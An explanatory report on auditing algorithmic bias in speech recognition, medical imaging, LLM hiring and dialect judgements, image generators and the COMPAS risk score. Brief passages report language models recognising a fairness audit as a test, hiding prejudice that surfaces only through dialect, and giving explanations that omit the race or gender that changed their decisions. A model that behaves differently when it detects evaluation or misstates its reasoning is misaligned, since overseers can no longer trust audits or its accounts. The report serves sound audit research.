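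In health care, a transcript may become part of a patient's record. *Decoding disparities* tested four systems on conversations between home-care nurses and their Black and white patients. Amazon's general service was the most accurate, yet its average word error rate was 59% and its median 39%. On utterances of fewer than five words, the rate was 86%, mainly because the software attributed words to the wrong speaker. With this many errors, the transcripts would not be safe to use unchecked even if error rates were equal for Black and white patients.

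### Missed disease in medical images

Underdiagnosis means that a tool labels a sick patient as healthy, which may delay treatment. Overdiagnosis is the opposite error and may lead to needless tests. Overall accuracy does not distinguish between them, as this invented example shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who are sick | 200 | 200 |
| Sick patients labelled healthy | 20 (10%) | 60 (30%) |
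| Healthy patients labelled sick | 80 (10%) | 40 (5%) |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The tool is equally accurate in both groups, but a sick person in group B is three times as likely to go undiagnosed.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, tested classifiers on three large collections of chest X-rays and a fourth drawn from several sources. The classifiers consistently underdiagnosed patients from groups that medicine has historically served badly, such as women, Black people and poorer people. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review of the field, reports that the gaps can be larger for people who belong to two of these groups, such as Black women.

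Some newer medical systems are foundation models, which learn from very large collections of data and can then perform many tasks. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one that learns from images and text together on MIMIC, a large collection of chest X-rays. The underdiagnosis rates of women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. The older group had 29,209 cases and the younger had 25,350, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

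In that study, groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, as in the invented table. This suggests that, as in face matching, the model's scores are generally higher for some groups than for others. If so, the model may distinguish sick patients from healthy ones equally well within each group. Differences in how common disease is could also contribute. Illness becomes more common with age, so a model that detects signs of age in an image may be more likely to classify older patients as sick.

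These two studies examined research models, and their error rates do not necessarily apply to the products that hospitals buy.

Tools that diagnose skin disease perform worse on darker skin. Researchers often score them by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect tool scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pooled the results of earlier studies, found that the AUROC was 0.07 lower for darker skin. If a tool scored 0.90 on lighter skin and 0.83 on darker skin, it would rank 10 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order for lighter skin and 17 for darker skin. AUROC does not measure how many cancers a tool would miss, because that also depends on the score above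 which the tool flags a case.

Accuracy depends on where and how a picture is taken, as well as on skin tone. The same analysis found the best results in specialist clinics and the worst with smartphone pictures. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the winning algorithm in a 2019 competition had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each diagnosis) of 82.0% on familiar kinds of images, but 58.8% on a collection that better reflected the variety of real clinics. A tool that works well on darker skin in a specialist's photographs may still fail on pictures from a patient's phone.

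### When the recorded diagnosis is wrong

Calculating any of these error rates requires knowing which patients were sick. In large X-ray collections, that information usually comes from radiologists' written reports, which contain mistakes. If doctors miss disease more often in one group, a tool trained on their reports may repeat the pattern, and an audit that uses the same reports will not detect it.

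Suppose two groups each contain 100 sick patients, and doctors overlooked 5 in the first group and 20 in the second. If an audit treated the doctors' diagnoses as correct, a tool that copied them exactly would appear to make no errors in either group, although it would miss four times as many sick people in the second. A better tool that found all 200 would appear to raise 5 false alarms in the first group and 20 in the second, so it would score worse for correcting the doctors' bias.

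A stronger check uses evidence that does not depend on the first doctor's opinion. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes how Daneshjou and colleagues tested skin-disease tools on a varied set of images with diagnoses confirmed by laboratory examination of the tissue. The tools did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. But doctors take tissue only from spots that worry them, so any cancers they overlook on dark skin never enter the collection.

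### Race in an X-ray

Software can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, although radiologists cannot. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. According to *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, the models succeeded with several types of image and on data from other sources. They succeeded even when the researchers had degraded the pictures so badly that experts could no longer recognise them as medical images. Age and tissue density did not explain the result, and no single region of the image held the information.

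The finding worries researchers because a hospital cannot prevent a diagnostic tool from using a patient's race just by withholding that information, and a doctor who looks at the image cannot see whether race has influenced the tool's answer.

Researchers disagree about what the models detect. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* repeated the experiment with ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex well, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well between institutions. The study concludes that the models had used shortcuts, meaning other characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups in the data. Race is an imprecise social category, so a clear sign of it in the heart would be surprising.

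The ultrasound and X-ray results can both be right, since different images may contain different information. Even if the shortcut explanation is right, a model that can guess race from characteristics associated with it may also use them to guess a diagnosis, and its errors would then still differ by race. But a model that can predict race does not necessarily use race when it looks for disease. Only a comparison of its diagnostic errors between groups can show whether patients are worse off.

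### Which remedies have worked

Koenecke and colleagues sensibly recommended training on more varied speech, but balanced data may not be enough, as with gender classifiers. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2023 study of Irish in which a system trained on balanced amounts of each dialect still performed unequally across dialects. They suggest focusing training on the features that cause errors.

Daneshjou and colleagues reduced the skin-tone gap in their test by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* warns that image generators, a possible source of dark-skin examples, can produce pictures that are useless for diagnosis.

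Developers can adapt a speech recognition system to the voice of a person with a speech disorder. Alsayegh and Masood cite earlier research in which this adaptation cut the word error rate by about 37%. A rate of 60% would fall to about 38%, which is still more than one error for every three words. The user also has to record samples first, which can be tiring for someone who finds speaking difficult.

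Adding a written instruction is easier to try. GPT-4o sometimes switched to another language when transcribing speakers with severe dysarthria, and telling it to transcribe word for word lowered its error rate on those speakers from 60.1% to 52.9%. Gemini models did not benefit consistently, and some of their results got worse.

Better recordings and photographs should reduce errors for everyone, but they narrow the gap between groups only if poor quality affects one group more than another. Background noise explains little of the gap for speakers with aphasia. Mei and colleagues found that having aphasia raised the word error rate by 7 percentage points after they allowed for background noise, pauses and the speaker's demographic characteristics.

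A gap can shrink because a tool gets worse for the group it served better. In the invented X-ray example, the tool misses 10% of sick patients in group A and 30% in group B. A developer could close the gap by making the tool miss 30% in both groups, which would leave 40 more people in group A undiagnosed and help nobody in group B. A different threshold for group B might instead close the gap by reducing the share of sick patients missed in that group to 10%, but it would also cause more false alarms. Bahiru and colleagues' gender classifier narrowed the gap between Black women and Black men partly by making more errors on the men.

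## Language and image models tested with changed names, dialects and prompts

When an employer asks a chatbot whether to interview somebody, there is usually no right answer, so auditors of language models rely on paired tests that change only a name, a pronoun or a dialect. A request for a picture of "a person" has no right answer either, so auditors of image generators count how often each demographic group appears across many pictures.

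### From fictitious applicants to paired prompts

Paired tests began as a way to study human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names had a callback rate of roughly 9.7%, about 50% higher than the 6.5% rate for those with distinctively Black names. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported that, across about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, the gap in favor of white names was 1.6 percentage points after adjusting for differences between employers and types of job.

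In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) followed the 2022 design but replaced employers with language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. They told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer each applicant a phone interview, which gave 24,024 pairs of answers per model.

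Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer cancel out, so the gap depends only on the others:

gap = (b − c) / n

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant got a yes, c is the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, and n is the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. McNemar's test calculates (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) to check whether chance could explain such an imbalance. Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level, and GPT-3.5-turbo's value is about 186. For GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, b was 871 and c was 904, so the value is only 0.6.

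Although its average gap was near zero, GPT-5.4-mini treated the two applicants differently in 7.4% of pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The differences went in both directions about equally. Particular names may help or hurt an applicant whatever race they suggest, or the model's answers on borderline candidates may be partly random. A name may therefore still change individual decisions even when the average gap is near zero.

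Names are also an imperfect signal of race. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that names can suggest education, income and citizenship too, and a name that has gone out of fashion hints at age. Models can also miss the intended signal. Keita and colleagues added names, memberships and languages to résumés and asked four models which group each applicant belonged to. The models identified the intended group at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants, but only 8% of the time for white applicants, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A test of "Black against white" may therefore compare applicants whose race is marked with applicants whose race is unspecified.

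Adding a name to a résumé can also change its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a nameless copy. Some models scored the named versions lower and others scored them higher. One Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score whether the added name was Black, Hispanic or white. An auditor who compared only the named versions would have found no racial gap in that case and missed the effect.

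### Hiring audits that disagree

The best-known audit to find a preference for white and male names, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), tested three embedding models rather than chatbots. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and an employer can use one to find the résumés most similar to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan put different first names on 554 résumés, measured their similarity to 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and checked whose résumés ranked in the top 10%. With three models and nine occupations, they had 27 tests for each comparison between groups of names.

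White names were significantly ahead in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names were ahead in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names fared worst, with white men's names ahead of them in all 27 tests. These are percentages of tests, not applicants, so they don't show how many people would lose an interview, and they are not comparable with Gao and colleagues' callback gaps.

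The result also depends on how common the names are. In the main tests, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used white and Black names of equal frequency, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%. The main tests come closer to what real applicants would face, since Black Americans' names are on average rarer. But the reversal suggests that much of the apparent racial preference was a preference for common names, which would also hurt a white applicant with an unusual name.

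Newer chat models mostly lean the other way. These are some of Gao and colleagues' results, with the favoured group and the size of the gap in percentage points:

| Model | Released | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | white, 2.1 | men, 1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | March 2024 | no clear gap | women, 5.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | July 2024 | Black, 0.6 | women, 1.9 |
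| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | July 2024 | Black, 3.0 | women, 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | Black, 1.0 | women, 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | February 2026 | Black, 1.0 | women, 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | no clear gap | no clear gap |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | April 2026 | Black, 1.6 | women, 0.7 |

Most of these gaps are small, but a gap of a given size matters more when a model accepts fewer applicants. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only about a quarter of applicants, so a gap of 5.8 percentage points meant that women got roughly 26% more callbacks than men.

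Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps in the same direction. The models showed almost no gap when prompts were short and simple and included an instruction not to discriminate. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, the open model Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Marks works at Anthropic, which makes Claude 4 Sonnet.

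Meta's page praises diversity, which might have led the models to favour minorities. Karvonen and Marks tested this by deleting every phrase about diversity, and the gaps stayed about the same size. They did not identify what else in the longer prompts caused them.

### What might explain the reversal

The type of model is one likely reason. An embedding model only measures how alike two texts are. Chat models are trained further, with developers rewarding acceptable answers, and this may have taught them to avoid disadvantaging Black and female applicants, or even to overcompensate. Gao and colleagues favour this explanation, but they didn't compare any model before and after that training. OpenAI's models fit the explanation, moving from a preference for white names in 2023 to a slight preference for Black names in 2024 and no clear gap in 2026. However, the preference for white names appears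 in only one of the 14 models, which is also the only one from 2023. Training practice also can't fully explain the results, because Meta's larger Llama-3.3-70B showed no clear racial gap a few months after the smaller Llama had shown the biggest.

Results also depend on what the model is asked to do. Keita and colleagues asked five older models to estimate a salary instead of deciding on an interview. They wrote 2,484 résumés in twelve versions each, for men and women from six ethnic groups, and prompted every model to read them once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The men's versions got the higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini's estimates averaged $899 higher for men, although the same model had selected more women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' audit.

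Part of that salary gap came from the wording. The women's versions described the applicant with words such as "empathetic", and the men's with words such as "decisive". To separate the effect of wording from that of gender, Keita and colleagues swapped the descriptions in 300 résumés, so that some men had the women's wording and some women had the men's. The men's wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role tested. A man's name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in four of the eight, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Real résumés may well differ in wording this way, so the full gap is relevant to employers, but only the part due to name, title and pronouns is the effect of gender alone.

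### The models of 2026

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) tested newer chat models from five companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The models received job applications, credit applications and descriptions of patients arriving at an emergency department. The researchers combined twelve basic profiles in each field with 40 names. The models scored people from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four people at a time.

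None of the 36 planned comparisons between white and other applicants was significant after correction for the number of tests. The shortlisting rates of Black and white job applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, and chance could easily produce a larger gap. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, which is consistent with a small preference but was not significant after the correction.

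A test that finds no gap may be too weak to detect one, so Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to some of the rankings to check whether their method would detect them. It measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. With extra data, they could rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 places in the ranking of job applicants. For lending and emergency care, their test was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid.

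They also found that models can recognise an audit. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models also ranked applications equal when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. To make the audit harder to recognise, the researchers mixed strong and weak applications while keeping their overall quality equal across groups. Only 2% of the models' open-ended answers then mentioned a fairness test.

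The order of the applications affected the rankings at least as much as race did. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Mistakes in an audit's design can also look like discrimination. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to face a penalty of 0.32. But in that part of the test, Black names were on weaker applications, and comparing applications of similar strength reduced the penalty to 0.01.

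These results are encouraging for simple screening prompts, but they don't show what happens in practice. Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal and mostly switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Karvonen and Marks had also found almost no gap with simple prompts, and a gap appeared only when they added details about the company.

### Judgements from dialect

The way a person writes can reveal their background even if nobody mentions it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear speakers of two dialects and judge their character. They gave pairs of texts to twelve versions of five language models. The texts in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in African American English and the other in standard American English. For example, one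 text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and its counterpart began "I am so happy". They then measured how strongly each model associated the writer with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They found similar results with other texts that also differed in meaning, as real messages do.

The researchers compared the adjectives with those Americans had chosen for Black people in surveys since 1933. When they asked the models directly about African Americans, most answers were more favourable than in any survey. The adjectives the models associated with the dialect were more negative than in any survey, and closest to those from the 1930s. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, the strongest associations were all positive when the question named African Americans and all negative when only the dialect indicated the speaker's race. Hofmann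 and colleagues conclude that training with human feedback hides prejudice without removing it.

The associations also affected decisions. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In invented criminal cases, they chose conviction and the death penalty more often for these writers. Tests with Appalachian English and texts containing random errors showed that a general bias against non-standard language does not fully explain the pattern. The court cases were highly artificial, however, because the models had little information beyond a short text unrelated to the crime.

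Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the method to ten models whose weights anyone can download, and to judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. They used 260 sentences, each in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. For every adjective they calculated

q = log P(adjective | dialect) − log P(adjective | standard American English)

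with an adjustment for the adjective's length. A q of 0 means that the dialect made no difference, and 0.18 means that the adjective became about 20% more likely. Negative adjectives had an average q of 0.15 for African American English and 0.12 for Nigerian Pidgin. For Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige, they became less likely (−0.17).

Abdullah and Orji's own figures cast doubt on their claim that Nigerian Pidgin is the most severely penalised overall. Positive adjectives, as well as negative ones, became more likely after a sentence in Pidgin, and the models raised the probability of "loud" and "quiet" for a roommate by nearly the same amount. Subtracting the shift in positive adjectives from the shift in negative ones leaves 0.02 to 0.08 for Pidgin, depending on the setting, and 0.25 to 0.31 for African American English. The models may have been reacting to Pidgin mainly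 as unfamiliar text. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

The evidence of a penalty for African American English is more convincing, because negative adjectives rose while positive ones fell, but the penalty is still small. When the researchers replaced the dialect sentences with trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue, the shifts were only modestly smaller.

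*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) reports more bias when a model judged tweets in the two dialects together than when it judged them separately. Naming the dialects increased the bias further, which is hard to reconcile with the favourable answers Hofmann and colleagues got when they named the racial group. The difference may arise because models respond cautiously to a racial label but treat a dialect label as a prompt to judge the language.

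*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites two possible causes from earlier research. Filters used to clean training data remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in some major collections. The reward models that score answers during training also tend to score standard English higher. Both would affect chat models, including new ones, so Vohra and Ravikiran's clean results for names may not apply to dialect.

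### Who appears in a picture of "a person"

To audit an image generator, researchers repeat a prompt that specifies no gender or race, label the people in the pictures, and compare the share of each group with its share of a reference population. One summary of the difference is the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − rᵢ|

where pᵢ is a group's share of the pictures and rᵢ its share of the reference population. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they have no group in common.

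*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* applied such prompts to Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in January 2026. Roberto Balestri of the University of Bologna generated 400 pictures per prompt with each model, 3,200 in all. The software DeepFace labelled these shares as women:

| Prompt | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
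| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

D is 0.44 for Gemini and 0.21 for GPT when measured against a population that is half female. Pooling the two models would give 61.5% women and a D of 0.12, because their opposite biases partly cancel out. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its training data, but the audit covered only images and can't test that explanation.

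The two models produced similar results for race. The software labelled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 96.9% of those in GPT's as white. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures, and 38 Black and six Asian people in GPT's. The size of the imbalance depends on the reference population, but white people make up far less than 96% of the population of the world or of the United States.

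Errors in the labels can distort all of these figures. DeepFace often mistakes women for men but rarely the reverse, as *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* found with pictures from an older generator. If it recognises 80% of the women in GPT's pictures and 98.5% of the men, a measured share of 29.4% women would mean a true share of about 36%, so GPT would still draw mostly men. The same weakness can't explain Gemini's result, because mistaking women for men would make its share of women look too low.

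The racial labels are less reliable. For the prompt "a person", about 71% of Gemini's faces had a Fitzpatrick skin type of III or darker, yet the software labelled nearly all of the people it drew as white. Some may have looked Latino or Middle Eastern to a human viewer. Make-up may also explain part of the mismatch, since Gemini drew mostly women and often gave them blush, which darkens the measured skin tone. The labels for GPT's pictures are less doubtful, because around nine in ten faces had one of the two lightest skin types.

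Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, tested their labelling software, FairFace, before relying on it. On real photographs, it was right about gender 97% of the time, race 90% and age 73%. They also asked the image generators for specific people, such as a young Asian woman, and compared the labels with the request. This check works only if the generator draws what was requested. FairFace did badly on Indian and Latino faces, so they merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into one group. Nineteen human raters also often confused the three, so better software may not solve the problem.

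Wei and colleagues generated 56,000 faces with eight freely available models, four Western and four Chinese. In six of the models, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces. Young Black women made up 1.3% of faces on average, a quarter of what the researchers expected from an unbiased generator. Asking for a sad or fearful person shifted the results towards white, middle-aged men. The Chinese models had much the same biases as the Western ones, even with prompts in Chinese.

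### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles, and all the large gaps they found appeared despite them. Keita and colleagues gave models the role of a senior expert trained in fairness. Compared with the ordinary recruiter role, this narrowed the gender gap in some models and widened it in others.

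Asking models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the racial gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's tests. The gap returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations also did not reveal the bias. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned either.

Employers can delete names, but other details may still reveal race. Karvonen and Marks removed names from job applications and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college such as Howard or at a mainly white university such as Georgetown. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. The colleges may differ in other ways that matter to an employer, but editing the models internally to target race also shrank this gap, which suggests that race was at least part of the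 reason.

That edit changes the numbers a model computes as it reads. Karvonen and Marks first ran each model on texts about Black and white people and averaged its internal activations for each group. The difference between the averages, after scaling, gives a direction u that corresponds to race. They then replaced every activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − m)u

where u has length 1 and m is the midpoint between the two groups. If Black applicants average 1 along this direction and white applicants 3, every applicant is set to 2, and the rest of the activation stays as it was. The researchers did the same for gender.

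In the four open models that Karvonen and Marks edited, the gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. The directions came from a separate set of invented texts, so the edit was not tailored to the résumés. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the largest loss in Gemma-3 12B. An employer who rents a commercial model can't make the edit, because it requires access to the model's internals. Karvonen and Marks tested it only for gaps between Black and white applicants and between men and women.

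Kondapally and colleagues trained models to give the same judgement whichever dialect a tweet was in. This reduced the average gap on some traits when the models saw one tweet at a time, but not consistently when they saw two side by side.

Rewording a prompt can greatly change an image generator's output without fixing its bias. Replacing "a human being" with "someone" raised the share of women in GPT's pictures from 0.8% to 72.5%, but the people shown were still overwhelmingly white.

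## Risk scores in courts, health care and welfare

A risk score estimates the chance of a particular outcome for one person, such as a new arrest, an expensive illness or a mistake in a benefit claim. The estimate can turn out right or wrong, unlike a chatbot's opinion of a job applicant. To build a score, a developer gathers records of past cases, chooses an outcome to predict, and uses software to find which facts about people are associated with it. Officials then act on everyone who scores above a threshold, or work down a list ranked by score.

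The outcome that a score predicts, called its target, is rarely what officials want to know. Courts want to predict who will commit a crime but have records of whom the police arrested, hospitals want to predict who needs care but have bills for those who received it, and welfare offices want to find incorrect claims but have files only on claims that somebody decided to investigate. A score that predicts these records perfectly can still be biased if the mismatch is worse for one group.

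### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, made by the American company Northpointe, uses a questionnaire to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but not traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. It treats any score above 4, the top of Northpointe's "low" range, as a prediction that the person will reoffend.

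| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher scores followed by a new arrest | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher risk score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

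Northpointe replied that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. The positive predictive value (PPV), in the last row of the table, supports the company, since it was slightly higher for Black defendants. Among defendants with low scores, Black defendants were also rearrested more often (35%) than white defendants (29%). By this test, the scores were, if anything, slightly too low for Black defendants.

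Both calculations are correct, but they divide by different groups of people. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher score, and it matters most to a defendant who will not be arrested again. The PPV is the share of people with higher scores who went on to a new arrest, and it matters most to a judge, who knows the defendant's score but not whether a new arrest will follow.

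Differences in age and criminal record explain part of the gap in false positives. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high. Raising ProPublica's cut-off from 4, which some critics thought too low, to 7 still leaves a large gap.

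The scores fail Northpointe's own test when men are compared with women. Among people with scores of 8 to 10, about 61% of men but 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, so a judge who read the scores the same way for both sexes would overestimate the risk from women. For a score to mean the same for both, men and women had to be scored differently. Northpointe sold a separate scale for women, but Broward County did not use it.

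ProPublica's data also contained errors. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* acknowledged one that affected four of 10,985 defendants and did not change the results. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a more serious one. When ProPublica had less than two years of records after a person's score, it dropped the person if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45% to about 36%, and lowers the PPV as well. ProPublica's main finding still holds because the false positive and false negative rates hardly change. The first is calculated only among people with no new arrest, and the second only among people with one.

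### Why the two tests conflict

Suppose a share p of a group will reoffend, and a tool flags a share TPR (the true positive rate) of those people. Out of n people, it correctly flags TPR × p × n. If PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × n people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

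FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, the only part that can differ is p/(1 − p), which depends on the base rate. Here is an invented example with both set at 60%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
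| False positive rate | 40% (200 of 500) | 17% (120 of 700) |

The tool flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in either group. Yet among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

The formula explains much of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found. In its data, 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants were arrested again. If COMPAS's overall PPV (61.4%) and TPR (62.6%) had applied to both groups, the false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because, among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS had also flagged a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants.

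Chouldechova states the general result that when base rates differ between two groups, a tool with the same positive predictive value for each cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, except in trivial cases, such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores that are probabilities, without any threshold. They set three conditions:

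- Calibration: of the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance among people who do not reoffend: their average score is the same in both groups.
- Balance among people who do reoffend: their average score is also the same in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

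p = (1 − p)x + py

which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The one escape is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it comes close to one of the two exceptions.

The result applies to any method of assigning risk, including a judge's private estimate.

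### Which test should give way

The theorems don't settle which kind of equality to give up, but Chouldechova lists three options. A court could keep the PPV equal and equalise the false positive rates, but COMPAS would then have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, instead of 28%. It could equalise the false negative rates instead, but the false positive rates would still differ. Or it could let the PPV differ, for example by setting a different threshold for each group, which Chouldechova thinks may be the best choice in some cases. The objection to separate thresholds is that two people with the same score and the same chance of a new arrest would be treated differently because of their race.

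Her argument for equal error rates depends on the penalty attached to a high score. If every defendant with a higher score spent 12 months in jail and everyone else went free, the Broward error rates imply that defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 5.4 months if they were Black and 2.8 if they were white. If a high score led to extra support instead of jail, as it is meant to with some American probation tools, a false positive would do much less harm and the case for equalising false positive rates would be weaker.

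Defenders of calibration reply that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, as well as on how the tool treats people. For example, two groups of 1,000 people could each have 500 who will reoffend. In the first group, half the people have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk, while in the second the risks are 40% and 60%. A tool that estimates everyone's risk exactly and flags anybody above 50% will wrongly flag 50 people in the first group and 200 in the second. The false positive rates are 10% and 40%, although the base rates are equal and the tool applies one rule to everybody.

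Error rates can also fall without helping anyone. Suppose police arrest another 500 people from the earlier table's group A for trivial offences, the tool gives them all low scores, and none of them reoffends. The false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%, but the tool still wrongly flags the same 200 people.

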